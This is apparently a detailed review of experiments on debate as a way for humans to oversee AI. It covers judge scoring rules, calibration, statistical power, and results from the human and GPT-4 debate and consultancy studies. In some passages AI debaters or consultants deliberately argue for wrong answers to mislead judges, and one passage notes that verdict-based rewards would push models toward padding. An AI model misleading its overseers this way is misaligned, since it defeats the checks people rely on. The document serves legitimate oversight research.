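| Moderately confident | +$0.45 / −$0.30 | 62.5–66.7% | +$0.40 / −$0.33 | 76.2–81.5% |
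| Completely confident | +$0.60 / −$0.60 | above 66.7% | +$0.45 / −$0.55 | above 81.5% |

The thresholds follow from the bonuses. Under the simple schedule, a judge who has probability $p$ of being right should move one notch off the centre when

$$0.30p - 0.05(1-p) > 0.15,$$

which means when $p$ is above $0.20/0.35$, or 57.1%. Parrish and colleagues give the thresholds for abstaining as 60% and 75%, because they compared expected payments in steps of five points.

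Under the simple schedule, a judge who wants to earn as much as possible moves the slider from abstaining to complete confidence as the chance of being right rises from 57% to 67%. A judge who is 70% sure and one who is 99% sure therefore give the same response if both are maximizing their earnings. A wrong verdict in the "completely confident" position may come from a judge who had sensible doubts but chose it for the higher expected pay.

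In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer. When Parrish and colleagues changed the schedule, they also told judges that knowing when to abstain was an important part of the work and that abstaining often would not disqualify them.

A badly chosen payment schedule can make confidence ratings nearly worthless. In a second experiment, on computer programs instead of stories, Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $9 for a right verdict at 100% confidence, $4 for a right one at 75%, and $2 for saying they were unsure. Wrong verdicts still earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%. An evaluator with no idea which verdict was right would therefore average $5 by reporting 100% confidence, compared with $2 for saying they were unsure. The researchers chose these payments to discourage noncommittal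 answers, and they warned readers not to treat the ratings as true probabilities.

### The logarithmic score

Michael and colleagues asked for a probability and scored it with

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. They paid judges by the hour whatever their scores, but ranked them on a leaderboard by average score. The judge's screen also showed what the current probabilities would earn if either answer proved right.

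The score is never positive. A judge who says 50% at the start scores −1, while one who gives the right answer 90% after two continuations scores $-0.152 - 0.10 = -0.252$, where the 0.10 is the length penalty. If the judge instead gives the wrong answer 90%, the right one gets 10%, and the score is $-3.322 - 0.10 = -3.422$. The table leaves out the length penalty and adds the Brier score, which Khan and colleagues used.

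| Confidence in chosen answer | Log score if right | Log score if wrong | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 75% | −0.415 | −2.000 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 90% | −0.152 | −3.322 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| 99% | −0.014 | −6.644 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

The scoring rule is strictly proper, which means that a judge gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what he or she believes. For instance, a judge who believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right can expect −0.72 by saying 80%, −0.92 by saying 95%, and −0.85 by saying 60%. Raising a claim from 90% to 99% gains about 0.14 if the judge is right and loses 3.32 if not, so it improves the expected score only if the judge's real chance of being right is above 96%. Michael and colleagues prove that the expected loss from misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler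 divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are the same.

The penalty of 0.05 per continuation stops judges from prolonging a debate until the debaters have quoted the whole story. Michael and colleagues chose it so that a judge who was 90% confident would still gain from another round that raised this to 92%. Undecided judges need a bigger change because the expected score is nearly flat around 50%, so a round has to take them to about 63% to offset the penalty. In practice, judges often stopped too soon. The researchers suspected this was because another round also took time and effort, which the scoring left out.

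Judges can be right often and still score poorly. Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, worse than if they had answered 50% and stopped immediately. The length penalty explains only about 0.2 points of that loss. Most of it came from judges who were confident in the wrong answer.

### Calibration and confident verdicts

A judge is well calibrated if verdicts given at 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time. To measure this, Michael and colleagues sorted verdicts into bins ten points wide, compared the average confidence in each bin with the share that were right, and averaged the differences. This is the expected calibration error. Take 100 verdicts, of which 60 are at 95% confidence and 51 of those are right, while 40 are at 65% and 28 of those are right. The differences are 10 and 5 points, so the error is

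$$0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

A judge can have a low calibration error without being useful. One who always says 50% and is right half the time has an error of zero. When Michael and colleagues included the judges' probabilities from every round, debates between AI models had the lowest error. They thought this was partly because many of those probabilities were close to 50%.

Small samples also inflate the measured calibration error, because chance differences in either direction count as errors. If the verdicts from the 154 human debates were spread evenly over the five bins between 50% and 100%, each bin would hold about 31, and even perfectly calibrated judges would show an error of about 0.06 by chance. The measured error for final verdicts in those debates was 0.11, so perhaps half of it reflects real miscalibration.

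The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), averaged over verdicts. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is also strictly proper, and judges can improve it by telling right answers from wrong ones as well as by being calibrated. Because the score for a verdict cannot exceed 1, one confident mistake worsens the average less than it would under the logarithmic score. Khan and colleagues limited this effect further by accepting only confidences between 5% and 95%.

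For training an AI system, it may be enough to know which verdicts to trust. Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts below 75% confidence and found that the rest, 65% of the total, were right 94% of the time. Since judges were right 88% of the time overall, the discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time:

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.65 \times 0.94}{0.35} \approx 0.77.$$

Studies that report the accuracy of confident verdicts should also report what share of all verdicts they kept. Experimenters can nearly always raise accuracy by keeping fewer verdicts, and the excluded questions may be the ones people most need help with.

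### False positives and changes of mind

Overall accuracy can hide which kinds of mistakes a judge makes. Suppose two judges each check 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The first approves 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and the second approves 30 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Both are 75% accurate, but the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers a judge approves, is 40% for the first and 10% for the second. If approval is the reward in training, the first judge rewards wrong answers four times as often.

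Wen and colleagues reported the false positive rate alongside the error rate. Their evaluators used a five-step scale to rate how likely the model's answer was to be right. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an undecided evaluator counted as rejecting the answer. In consultancy, the equivalent is how often a dishonest consultant wins. Debate has no separate false positive rate, because one side is always right and a judge who rejects the right answer must accept the wrong one.

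Experimenters can measure how a debate changes minds by questioning the same people before and after it. Carro and colleagues had participants choose between two statements and rate their confidence, then read the debate and do both again. Someone who already knew the answer would be right both times and so could not make the debate look effective. Asking twice is less necessary for debates about the stories, because nearly all judges start close to 50%.

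The change in accuracy was checked for significance with McNemar's test, which compares how many people switched to the right answer with how many switched away from it. People whose answer stayed the same are not counted. Say that 40 of 100 people are right before a debate and 55 after. If 20 switched to the right answer and 5 away from it, the test statistic is $15/\sqrt{25} = 3.0$, which is strong evidence. If 40 switched to the right answer and 25 away from it, the net gain is the same, but the statistic is $15/\sqrt{65} \approx 1.9$, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

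A before-and-after gain should also be compared with chance. Participants in the main debate condition began at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, and finished at 57.6%. More than half of that gain would have occurred even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. Accuracy in the consultancy group did not rise, which helps to rule out improvement from answering twice. But that group began at about 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy.

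Carro and colleagues also put people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and reported that the majority vote was correct 62.5% of the time. As with the single-turn votes, this figure is not directly comparable with the 57.6% for individuals, because it measures a group's vote rather than one judge's accuracy.

### How many verdicts a comparison needs

Suppose arguments raise accuracy from 72% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs this many independent verdicts in each condition:

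$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.72 \times 0.28 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{(0.77-0.72)^2} \approx 1{,}190.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The difference in accuracy is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed. About 260 verdicts per condition are enough to detect a rise from 74% to 84%, the difference Michael and colleagues found between consultancy and debate. They had 96 consultancies and 154 debates between people. With those numbers, a real difference of ten points would reach significance a little under half the time.

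Carro and colleagues planned for at least 200 participants across ten groups, aiming to detect a medium effect. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, that means a difference of half a standard deviation, or 25 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. A study of this size is reasonable for detecting large effects but would usually miss a gain of five points.

The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent. In the earlier example with easy questions and traps, two judges of the same question tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of about 0.38. If three judges answer each question, 1,200 verdicts count as only about 680 independent ones for estimating accuracy in one condition, because the number must be divided by $1 + 2 \times 0.38 = 1.76$. Using the same questions in both conditions recovers much of the loss, because a trap lowers both scores, but it doesn't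 help show whether the result would hold for other stories. The main experiment of Khan and colleagues had 953 verdicts but only 47 questions and 21 judges, so another thousand verdicts on the same 47 questions would have added little evidence about other stories.

The single-turn experiment was much larger. Its published data contain arguments for 1,472 questions, which at three judges per question makes about 4,400 verdicts in each condition. Even after a correction like the one above, an experiment of this size would probably have detected a five-point benefit. The two-turn experiment had far fewer judges. Its main analysis compared each judge's results across conditions, and the published statistics imply that it included 13 judges.

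Differences between judges can also be mistaken for differences between conditions. Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through the project, when the group of participants had changed, so better judges might have judged more of the debates. They fitted a model that let skill vary between judges and, for each judge, between conditions. Debate's advantage over consultancy remained statistically significant, but only barely ($p = 0.0487$).

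Judges also improve with practice. In the single-turn experiment, accuracy rose by about four points between a worker's first ten tasks and last ten, almost as much as the five-point effect in the calculation. If everyone had started with the passage alone and finished with the arguments, this improvement could have been mistaken for a benefit of debate. Parrish and colleagues had workers take the conditions in different orders, and nobody judged the same question twice. Khan and colleagues stopped telling judges whether they were right after training. Michael and colleagues kept giving feedback because they wanted judges to become as good as possible. But they let each person judge only one question per story, since one debate could reveal part of the plot needed for another.

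## Judges with 90 seconds or five minutes

Parrish and colleagues ran the single-turn and two-turn experiments at New York University and published both in 2022. They wanted to know whether language models could one day help people with texts that take too long to read, but paid people to write the arguments. Bowman, who worked on both experiments, explained in April 2022 that the language models of the time handled long texts poorly, so skilled human writers would show more clearly whether the approach was worth pursuing.

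### One argument for each answer

The researchers chose 14 writers from 112 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork, after a paid trial in which candidates read a story and wrote ten arguments about it. For the main task, each writer read a whole passage and then argued for one of the two answers to each question. The researchers didn't tell the writers which answers were right, although people who have read the whole story can usually tell. Writers earned $18 per passage, which took about an hour. They also earned a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had defended: $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published collection covers 112 passages and contains 2,944 arguments, half of them for right answers.

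The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To qualify, they had to pass a test on five short texts, which 249 of 400 candidates did. Each judge could study the question and both answers without a time limit, then started a timer and had 90 seconds with the rest of the material. Right after answering, the judge learned whether the answer was correct.

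### Extracts helped and arguments didn't

Judges were most accurate with the passage and extracts, and least accurate with the passage alone. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Parrish and colleagues showed this main result in a bar chart without giving the percentages, but an appendix lists accuracy by whether the distractor qualified through the hurried annotators' answers, the full readers' votes or both.

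| Why the distractor qualified | Passage only | Passage and extracts | Passage, extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried annotators only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The "workers" in Parrish and colleagues' table are probably the 194 main judges rather than a smaller pilot group. The paper usually calls the pilot group "pilot judges", and the table's figures fit a chart of the main judges' progress whose scale runs from 66% to 74%.

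About half of the questions belong in the top row. If the rest were split evenly between the two lower rows, overall accuracy was about 67% with the passage alone, 73% with the extracts added, and 71% with the arguments added as well. Whatever the split, adding the extracts raised accuracy by between 4.5 and 7.5 points, and then adding the arguments lowered it by 2 or 3.

Parrish and colleagues saw no clear effect of the arguments and didn't report a significance test. With about 4,400 verdicts per condition, chance could easily shift the difference by a point or two, so the arguments may have done slight harm. Some of the drop could also come from judges who ran out of time, because a blank counted as wrong and judges with arguments had the most to read. But these figures are very hard to reconcile with a real benefit of five points.

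The extracts helped most, by almost 10 points, on questions whose distractor had qualified only through the full readers. The arguments also lowered accuracy most on these questions, by 4.6 points. Perhaps a skilled writer can make a better case for a distractor that impresses people who know the story. Parrish and colleagues doubted this, because judges also did worse on these questions when they saw no arguments. The differences between the rows may just be noise.

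The writers' bonuses give a rough idea of how the pilot judges did. Writers defended an average of 14.2 answers per passage and five pilot judges voted on each, which makes 71 votes, about half of them on arguments for right answers. If the pilot judges were right a share $a$ of the time, the average bonus per passage, in dollars, should have been

$$35.5 \times 0.10a + 35.5 \times 0.50(1-a).$$

The actual average was 7.43 dollars, so $a$ was about 0.73. The pilot judges had passed a harder reading test than the main judges, but apparently did only slightly better than them when given arguments.

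### Whether the time limit was to blame

A judge who reads all the arguments and extracts at normal speed has almost no time left for the story, so the 90-second limit might explain the result. Parrish and colleagues varied the limit for their 55 pilot judges, starting with 60 seconds per question. Several judges said this was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half the questions in the second round. In the third round, half the questions had a 90-second limit and the rest had 120.

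Accuracy hardly changed. It rose very slightly between 60 and 90 seconds and was, if anything, a little lower at 120 than at 90. Extra time helped most when judges had only the passage. The researchers concluded that a lack of time to read the arguments didn't hold judges back much.

But all three time limits were short. With a 120-second limit, a judge who takes 105 seconds to read a full set of arguments and extracts has 15 seconds left, enough to follow up at most one or two claims. The pilot shows that another half minute made little difference, but not what judges would have done with ten minutes.

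Most of the main judges also finished before time ran out. Their median time was 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 with extracts added, and 57 with both extracts and arguments. So the extracts made judges faster as well as more accurate, presumably because they no longer had to search for the right part of the story.

Judges who spent longer on average were not more accurate, but the same judge might have done better with more time. The comparison is between different people. A slow judge may be a careful reader or just a slow one, and a fast judge may be good at searching.

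Judges improved with practice, but by about the same amount in every condition. If they had been learning to use the arguments, their accuracy should have risen more when they had arguments to read. Judges who did well with the passage alone also tended to do well with all the material, with a correlation of 0.43 between the two scores. Many judges may therefore have kept searching the story in much the same way once they had arguments.

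### What swayed the judges

Judges slightly favoured longer arguments. For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of judges who chose its answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points, relative to the share among judges who saw only the passage. This comparison is needed because a plausible answer might attract both more votes and a longer argument. The 500-character limit allows about 83 words, so a writer who used all of the space instead of half could expect about 5 points more support.

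Adding extracts had a similar effect. Each additional extract added about 4.2 points when judges also saw the arguments and 2.8 when they saw only the extracts. A writer who attached three extracts instead of one might therefore gain about 8 points.

Arguments for right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly in length, so preferring the longer one couldn't help judges find the right answer. But if a model were rewarded according to verdicts like these, that preference would train it to write as much as allowed, whichever answer it was defending.

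The researchers also searched for words that made arguments more successful and found none. Arguments that won all three votes had much the same common words as arguments that won none. These words included "ship" and "planet" because the arguments were about science fiction.

Afterwards, 91 judges answered a survey about their methods. Fifty-one said they had used the arguments. Another 21, almost a quarter, said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that the researchers couldn't classify. Judges who reported reading the extracts were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Whether they reported reading the arguments made no significant difference to their accuracy.

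People who say they read the extracts may be more diligent, so the survey can't prove that reading them helped. But the result is consistent with the experiment, in which judges did better with extracts whether or not they also had arguments. The judges' mistrust of the arguments was reasonable, because they knew that one of every two defended a wrong answer and they could read the story on screen instead. Parrish and colleagues called ignoring the arguments an unintended consequence of their design.

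Judges who can't see the story also rely on quotations. When Khan and colleagues surveyed the judges in their own experiment, 13 of the 16 who replied said they mostly used quotes to decide. But the quotes were the only parts of the story those judges could see, and only the debaters could explain them.

### Adding a reply

In the single-turn experiment, neither writer saw the other's argument, so if one of them quoted half a sentence and left out the half that mattered, the other couldn't point it out. Parrish and colleagues suspected this was one reason arguments hadn't helped, so they ran the two-turn experiment, which added a reply to each argument.

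Parrish and colleagues hired new writers for the replies, ten according to the main text and twelve according to the appendix. Each writer saw the question, both answers, and the two existing arguments with their extracts, then wrote a counter-argument to one of the arguments and could add new extracts. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the replies defending right answers and 85% of those defending wrong ones clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer.

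The result still differed from a live debate. The original writers wrote their arguments for a format without replies, so they had no reason to avoid claims that an opponent could easily refute. They also could not answer the criticism, so a judge who wanted to know whether it was fair had to check the story.

The judges were more experienced than those in the first experiment. The researchers hired 32 of 144 applicants on Upwork, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to people such as programmers. All 32 took part in a pilot, and the half who were most accurate after seeing the passage went on to the main experiment. This selection may have favoured people good at finding answers in a story over people good at weighing arguments.

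In the main experiment, a judge made two judgments on each question and had up to five minutes for each. That limit is roughly the sum of two times from the pilot, in which three quarters of the better judges finished with the first arguments and extracts within 101 seconds and three quarters finished with the passage within 195 seconds.

Judges had access to the passage for both judgments. In one condition, they saw the first arguments with their extracts and then the replies with theirs. In the other, they saw the same extracts at the same points but none of the arguments. The researchers left out a passage-only condition because the single-turn experiment had already shown that extracts help.

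### Results with five minutes

Judges could abstain. The first bonus schedule gave them only a weak incentive to do so, and a later one gave them a stronger incentive. The last column below leaves out abstentions.

| Material, with the passage | Incentive to abstain | Judgment | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | Weak | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
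| Extracts and arguments | Weak | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Extracts | Weak | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Extracts and arguments | Weak | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Extracts | Strong | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Extracts and arguments | Strong | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Extracts | Strong | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
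| Extracts and arguments | Strong | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Arguments didn't raise the share of right verdicts in any of the four comparisons. With the weak incentive, judges who had arguments made about a fifth more errors. They were also more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. With the strong incentive, judges who gave a verdict were equally accurate with and without arguments.

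The replies made almost no difference. Among judges who saw arguments, accuracy excluding abstentions fell from 78.1% to 77.7% under the weak incentive and rose from 82.0% to 82.9% under the strong one. Accuracy changed by nearly the same amounts among judges who saw only the additional extracts. If replies had often exposed misleading first arguments, the judges who read them should have improved more than those who didn't.

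Parrish and colleagues used an analysis of variance, a standard method for separating several influences on the same outcome, to test three factors: the presence of arguments, whether the judgment was the first or second, and the incentive to abstain. With abstentions left out, no factor or combination of factors had a significant effect on accuracy. When the researchers analysed the full confidence scale instead, only the incentive had a significant effect.

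In their conclusion, the researchers call debate "potentially harmful" to accuracy on this kind of task, especially when judges have little reason to abstain. The evidence for harm is weak. The difference under the weak incentive was not significant, and neither was the change in that difference when the incentive became stronger. The judges had also had more practice by then, which might account for some of the improvement. But the test can't rule out a modest benefit either. With data from 13 judges, it didn't detect a difference of about three points, and it would probably have missed one of the same size in the opposite direction.

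Good arguments could have raised the judges' accuracy by some 10 points, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the result. If judges with only extracts had guessed whenever they abstained, they would have been right about 79% of the time under the weak incentive, while people who read the entire story are right about 90% of the time. The 79% is higher than the roughly 73% that single-turn judges scored with the same kinds of material, as one would expect from selected judges with more time.

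In a survey after the pilot, most of the 28 judges said they looked for the argument that made more sense and watched for logical inconsistencies. Many relied on the extracts, using them more to rule an answer out than to confirm one. This method is sensible when one side is lying, but it works poorly against an accurate extract that stops just before the important words.

### Judges without the story

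In both main experiments, every judge had access to the passage and could read it instead if the arguments seemed useless. The experiments therefore measured how much arguments help a judge who also has extracts chosen by the debaters and limited time to read the passage, not how much a judge could learn from a debate alone.

The two-turn pilot tested whether arguments help judges who can't see the passage. Judges made their first two judgments without the passage or a time limit, some with arguments and extracts and others with only the extracts. If the judges with arguments had done better, that would have suggested that arguments contain useful information that judges can otherwise get from the passage. If they had done no better, withholding the passage would seem much less important.

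Parrish and colleagues give only the times for these judgments, not their accuracy, and don't announce a release of the pilot data. They did release the arguments and verdicts from the single-turn experiment, but those judges all had the passage.

In the pilot's third judgment, judges had the story and could spend up to five minutes with it, but the median time among the better half of judges was 117 seconds. At an average reading speed for fiction, that is enough for about 500 words, or a tenth of a typical passage. Judges in the single-turn experiment also stopped well before their limit. A longer limit may therefore do little by itself, because most judges decide they have seen enough long before they have checked everything.

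### What the null result means

Bowman announced the single-turn result on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and called it "a very slight update" towards thinking debate would be hard to use in practice. He said it probably shouldn't change anyone's opinion of debate in general unless they cared about this exact, very constrained version.

One reader asked whether a question with good arguments for two answers was a bad question. Bowman replied that one of the arguments was usually quite misleading, and that judges couldn't reliably tell which one in the time they had. People with unlimited time got about 90% right, so most of the questions had a right answer.

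Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, was more optimistic about longer debates. In a comment on Bowman's post, he said he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions. If they couldn't, he would consider that "a pretty significant update" about debate or about human reasoning. He also thought the debates might have to become quite complicated, and that some other method might be easier to get working.

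Bowman expected more from longer debates. With only one turn, he wrote, the judge has to be extremely careful because nobody else will catch a flaw. Several turns should be more forgiving, especially if the judge can influence where the debate goes.

The two-turn experiment was a weak test of these expectations. It added a single reply, written by someone new, and the judge couldn't ask questions. When Bowman reported the negative result under his original post, he said his group remained hopeful about debate in general, but not for this task or with such tight limits on time and discussion. Christiano's prediction concerned debates that could be as long and complicated as necessary, so the negative result doesn't count much against it.

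Beth Barnes, who had tried debates about a short story, doubted they would work reliably. Bowman accepted that debate would fail to reach the right conclusion in at least some non-trivial cases. He also wanted to know whether it tended to fail gracefully, meaning every debate would end with either the right answer or a draw.

In the two-turn experiment with arguments, the stronger incentive raised first-judgment abstentions by 19.3 points. Right verdicts fell by 12.2 points and wrong ones by 7.1, so about 37% of the extra abstentions replaced wrong verdicts. If judges had abstained at random, the figure would have been about 22%. Judges therefore had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong, but they fell well short of failing gracefully. They still gave the wrong answer 13% of the time, even after the researchers had told them that abstaining was far better than making a mistake.

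Later papers sometimes describe the 2022 results without making clear how much the judge's access to the story mattered. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that later researchers overcame the early failures by making debaters more persuasive. They include Michael and colleagues, whose best results came from human debaters, not a model optimised for persuasion. Elsewhere in the paper, they do point out that most positive results come from experiments in which the judge can't see the source.

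Carro and colleagues describe the 2022 debates as short and "without full information access". But the writers in those experiments had read the full stories, and the judges could see more of the text than judges in the later story experiments, who still did well. A lack of access therefore can't explain why the 2022 judges didn't do better.

Michael and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from the 2022 experiments, suggested three explanations. Their own debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another challenge. Their judges could question the debaters. The judges also couldn't skim the story, so they depended on what the debaters told them.

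Some evidence suggests that an extra turn matters little by itself. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. In a one-turn debate, judges hear two advisers who never respond to each other, as the single-turn judges did in 2022. The AI judges still became more accurate as training improved the debaters. This doesn't settle whether humans benefit from longer debates, or whether debaters write more honestly when they expect a challenge.

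The 2022 data fit the third explanation better. Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who could skim the story paid little attention to the arguments, and almost a quarter of the 91 surveyed judges said they had ignored them altogether. But 51 said they had used them, and they were no more accurate as a result.

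## Judges who see only the debate and have no time limit

Some of the 2022 judges ignored the arguments because they could search the story instead. Michael and colleagues hid the story in their 2023 experiment and let judges take as long as they liked. Judges of debates between people chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single human consultant. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, and their human judges were right 88% of the time.

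### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' training in Jewish legal argument. They held the debates between February and August 2023.

The judge first reads the question and both answers and gives each answer a probability. The two debaters, who have the story, write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then take turns. The judge can ask questions, request a longer quotation or tell a debater what still needs proving. The debaters see the judge's latest probabilities, and the judge can end the debate after any round. The software shows the judge the two speeches only when both are finished, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to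 write and the delay could give the answer away.

Debaters also compete on a leaderboard. Each one scores $\log_2(q)$, where $q$ is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Unlike judges, debaters are not penalized for long debates. Otherwise, a debater who expected to lose might argue badly to finish sooner.

One of the published debates is about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The question is why he sold them. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the distractor, mistakenly thinking the honest debater's evidence hadn't mentioned the arms. The judge then asked the honest debater why an ambulance mattered to the plot, and asked the other debater to quote the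 whole scene of the sale.

The honest debater explained the ambulance and, a round later, quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice in a stolen car. He had taken the invoice from the Cubans. At the judge's request, the dishonest debater quoted the scene of the sale, including Pashkov pocketing the invoice. The judge's final probability for the right answer was 99%. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the distractor and the judge didn't find the right answer. Michael and colleagues chose this pair of transcripts because it illustrates the difference well, so it isn't typical.

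"No time limit" could mean a very long time. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge apologised for having misread the evidence "last week".

### Results with people and with GPT-4

Michael and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of the human debaters, but the judges were always people.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Average judge score |
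|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Judges of human debates saw an average of 3.5% of the story, or about 160 words of quotation. Judges of human consultancies saw 5.8% but were less accurate. So the amount of quoted text can't explain debate's advantage, though the choice of text might. A dishonest consultant can fill the allowance with quotations that favour the wrong answer, whereas in a debate the honest debater is looking for quotations that count against it.

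Michael and colleagues suggest another reason debaters quoted less. A consultant's claims are not very convincing without evidence, but a debater's claim becomes more believable if the opponent fails to refute it. If so, the judges were using the arguments as well as the quotations.

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall, so if half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with those consultants. An honest consultant was therefore about as helpful as a debate, and debate's advantage came from the cases in which the consultant was lying.

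GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. GPT-4 lied badly, and judges who caught it lying knew which answer to choose. When they didn't catch it lying, they could never be sure it was honest.

It also made poor use of the story. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for humans. Judges gave it an average of 1.6 out of 5 for responding to the opponent's arguments. Human debaters also scored low, averaging 2.5.

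The judges' calibration was less impressive than their accuracy. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, barely more often than verdicts overall. When judges were less than 90% confident, they tended to be too cautious. Their average score in human debates was −0.89, only slightly better than the −1 they would have received for immediately answering 50%. The average scores in the other three conditions were below −1.

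### Objections to the ten-point difference

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant, with $p = 0.04$, but the estimate is very imprecise. The published percentages fit 130 right verdicts out of 154 and 71 out of 96. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.844 \times 0.156}{154} + \frac{0.740 \times 0.260}{96}} \approx 0.053,$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The true benefit of adding an opponent could be large or negligible.

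The four conditions also allow six pairwise comparisons, and only this one, human debate against human consultancy, significantly favoured debate. A strict correction for six comparisons would require $p$ to be below about 0.008, and this result would not meet that threshold. That correction is too harsh if the researchers cared mainly about one comparison from the start, and this is the obvious one to care about.

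Michael and colleagues didn't assign sessions to the four conditions at random, because they added consultancy only in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July. By then, the participants were experienced with human debates but still learning to judge consultancies. This could have made debate look better than it is. But the consultants were new too, and more practice might have made the dishonest ones harder to catch.

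The researchers checked for some of these problems. Debate barely kept its advantage when they modeled differences between judges. They also checked whether a few easy or difficult stories might have decided the outcome, in which case verdicts about the same story should have varied less than verdicts overall. They found no sign of this in human debates, where the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within a story, but the check is weak because stories averaged fewer than three debates each.

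No judge saw the quotations alone, without the debaters' explanations, and none of these checks makes up for that missing comparison. The 2022 experiments included a similar comparison, except that judges could also read the story, and the explanations didn't help. The 2023 results therefore support having two opponents present the evidence, but they don't show whether judges benefit from the opponents' explanations of it.

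### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues ran their human trials between November 2023 and January 2024. Their best debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old. In every round, each debater wrote 16 versions of its argument. Another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, estimated how likely each version was to persuade a judge, and the program used the version with the highest estimate. This method, which the researchers call best-of-16 sampling, makes debaters more persuasive without further training.

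Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words, with up to 150 words per argument. In the main test, 21 judges, paid $35 an hour, gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Unlike Michael's participants, these judges had not been chosen for their experience as debaters.

With debate the judges were right 88% of the time, and with consultancy 78%. Without a transcript they scored 60%, though on other questions.

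Each format had two versions. In interactive debates the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds, while in static debates the judge read a finished transcript and gave a verdict. For static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions. Debate beat consultancy in both the static ($p = 0.001$) and interactive ($p = 0.048$) versions.

Judges were equally accurate with static debates and with interactive ones, in which they could ask questions. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. If the verdicts were spread evenly over the four formats, each format had about 238, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would be roughly plus or minus six percentage points. So questions may still help a little, and they may help more when the debaters are people. In pilots without questions,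 Michael and colleagues found that judges stayed confused about basic points and that honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated how clear they had been. But that was an informal observation, and Khan's comparison is the only controlled test with human judges.

In the weeks before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller trials with different prompts, argument lengths and methods of selecting arguments. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%, including in a trial that compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Debate beat consultancy in every trial that included both.

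The first of these trials used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues and did not select the most persuasive arguments. Judges of its static debates were still right at least 86% of the time, compared with 78% in the earlier experiment. Better models therefore can't fully explain why Khan's AI debates went better. The prompts, judges and number of rounds differed, and chance may account for part of the gap.

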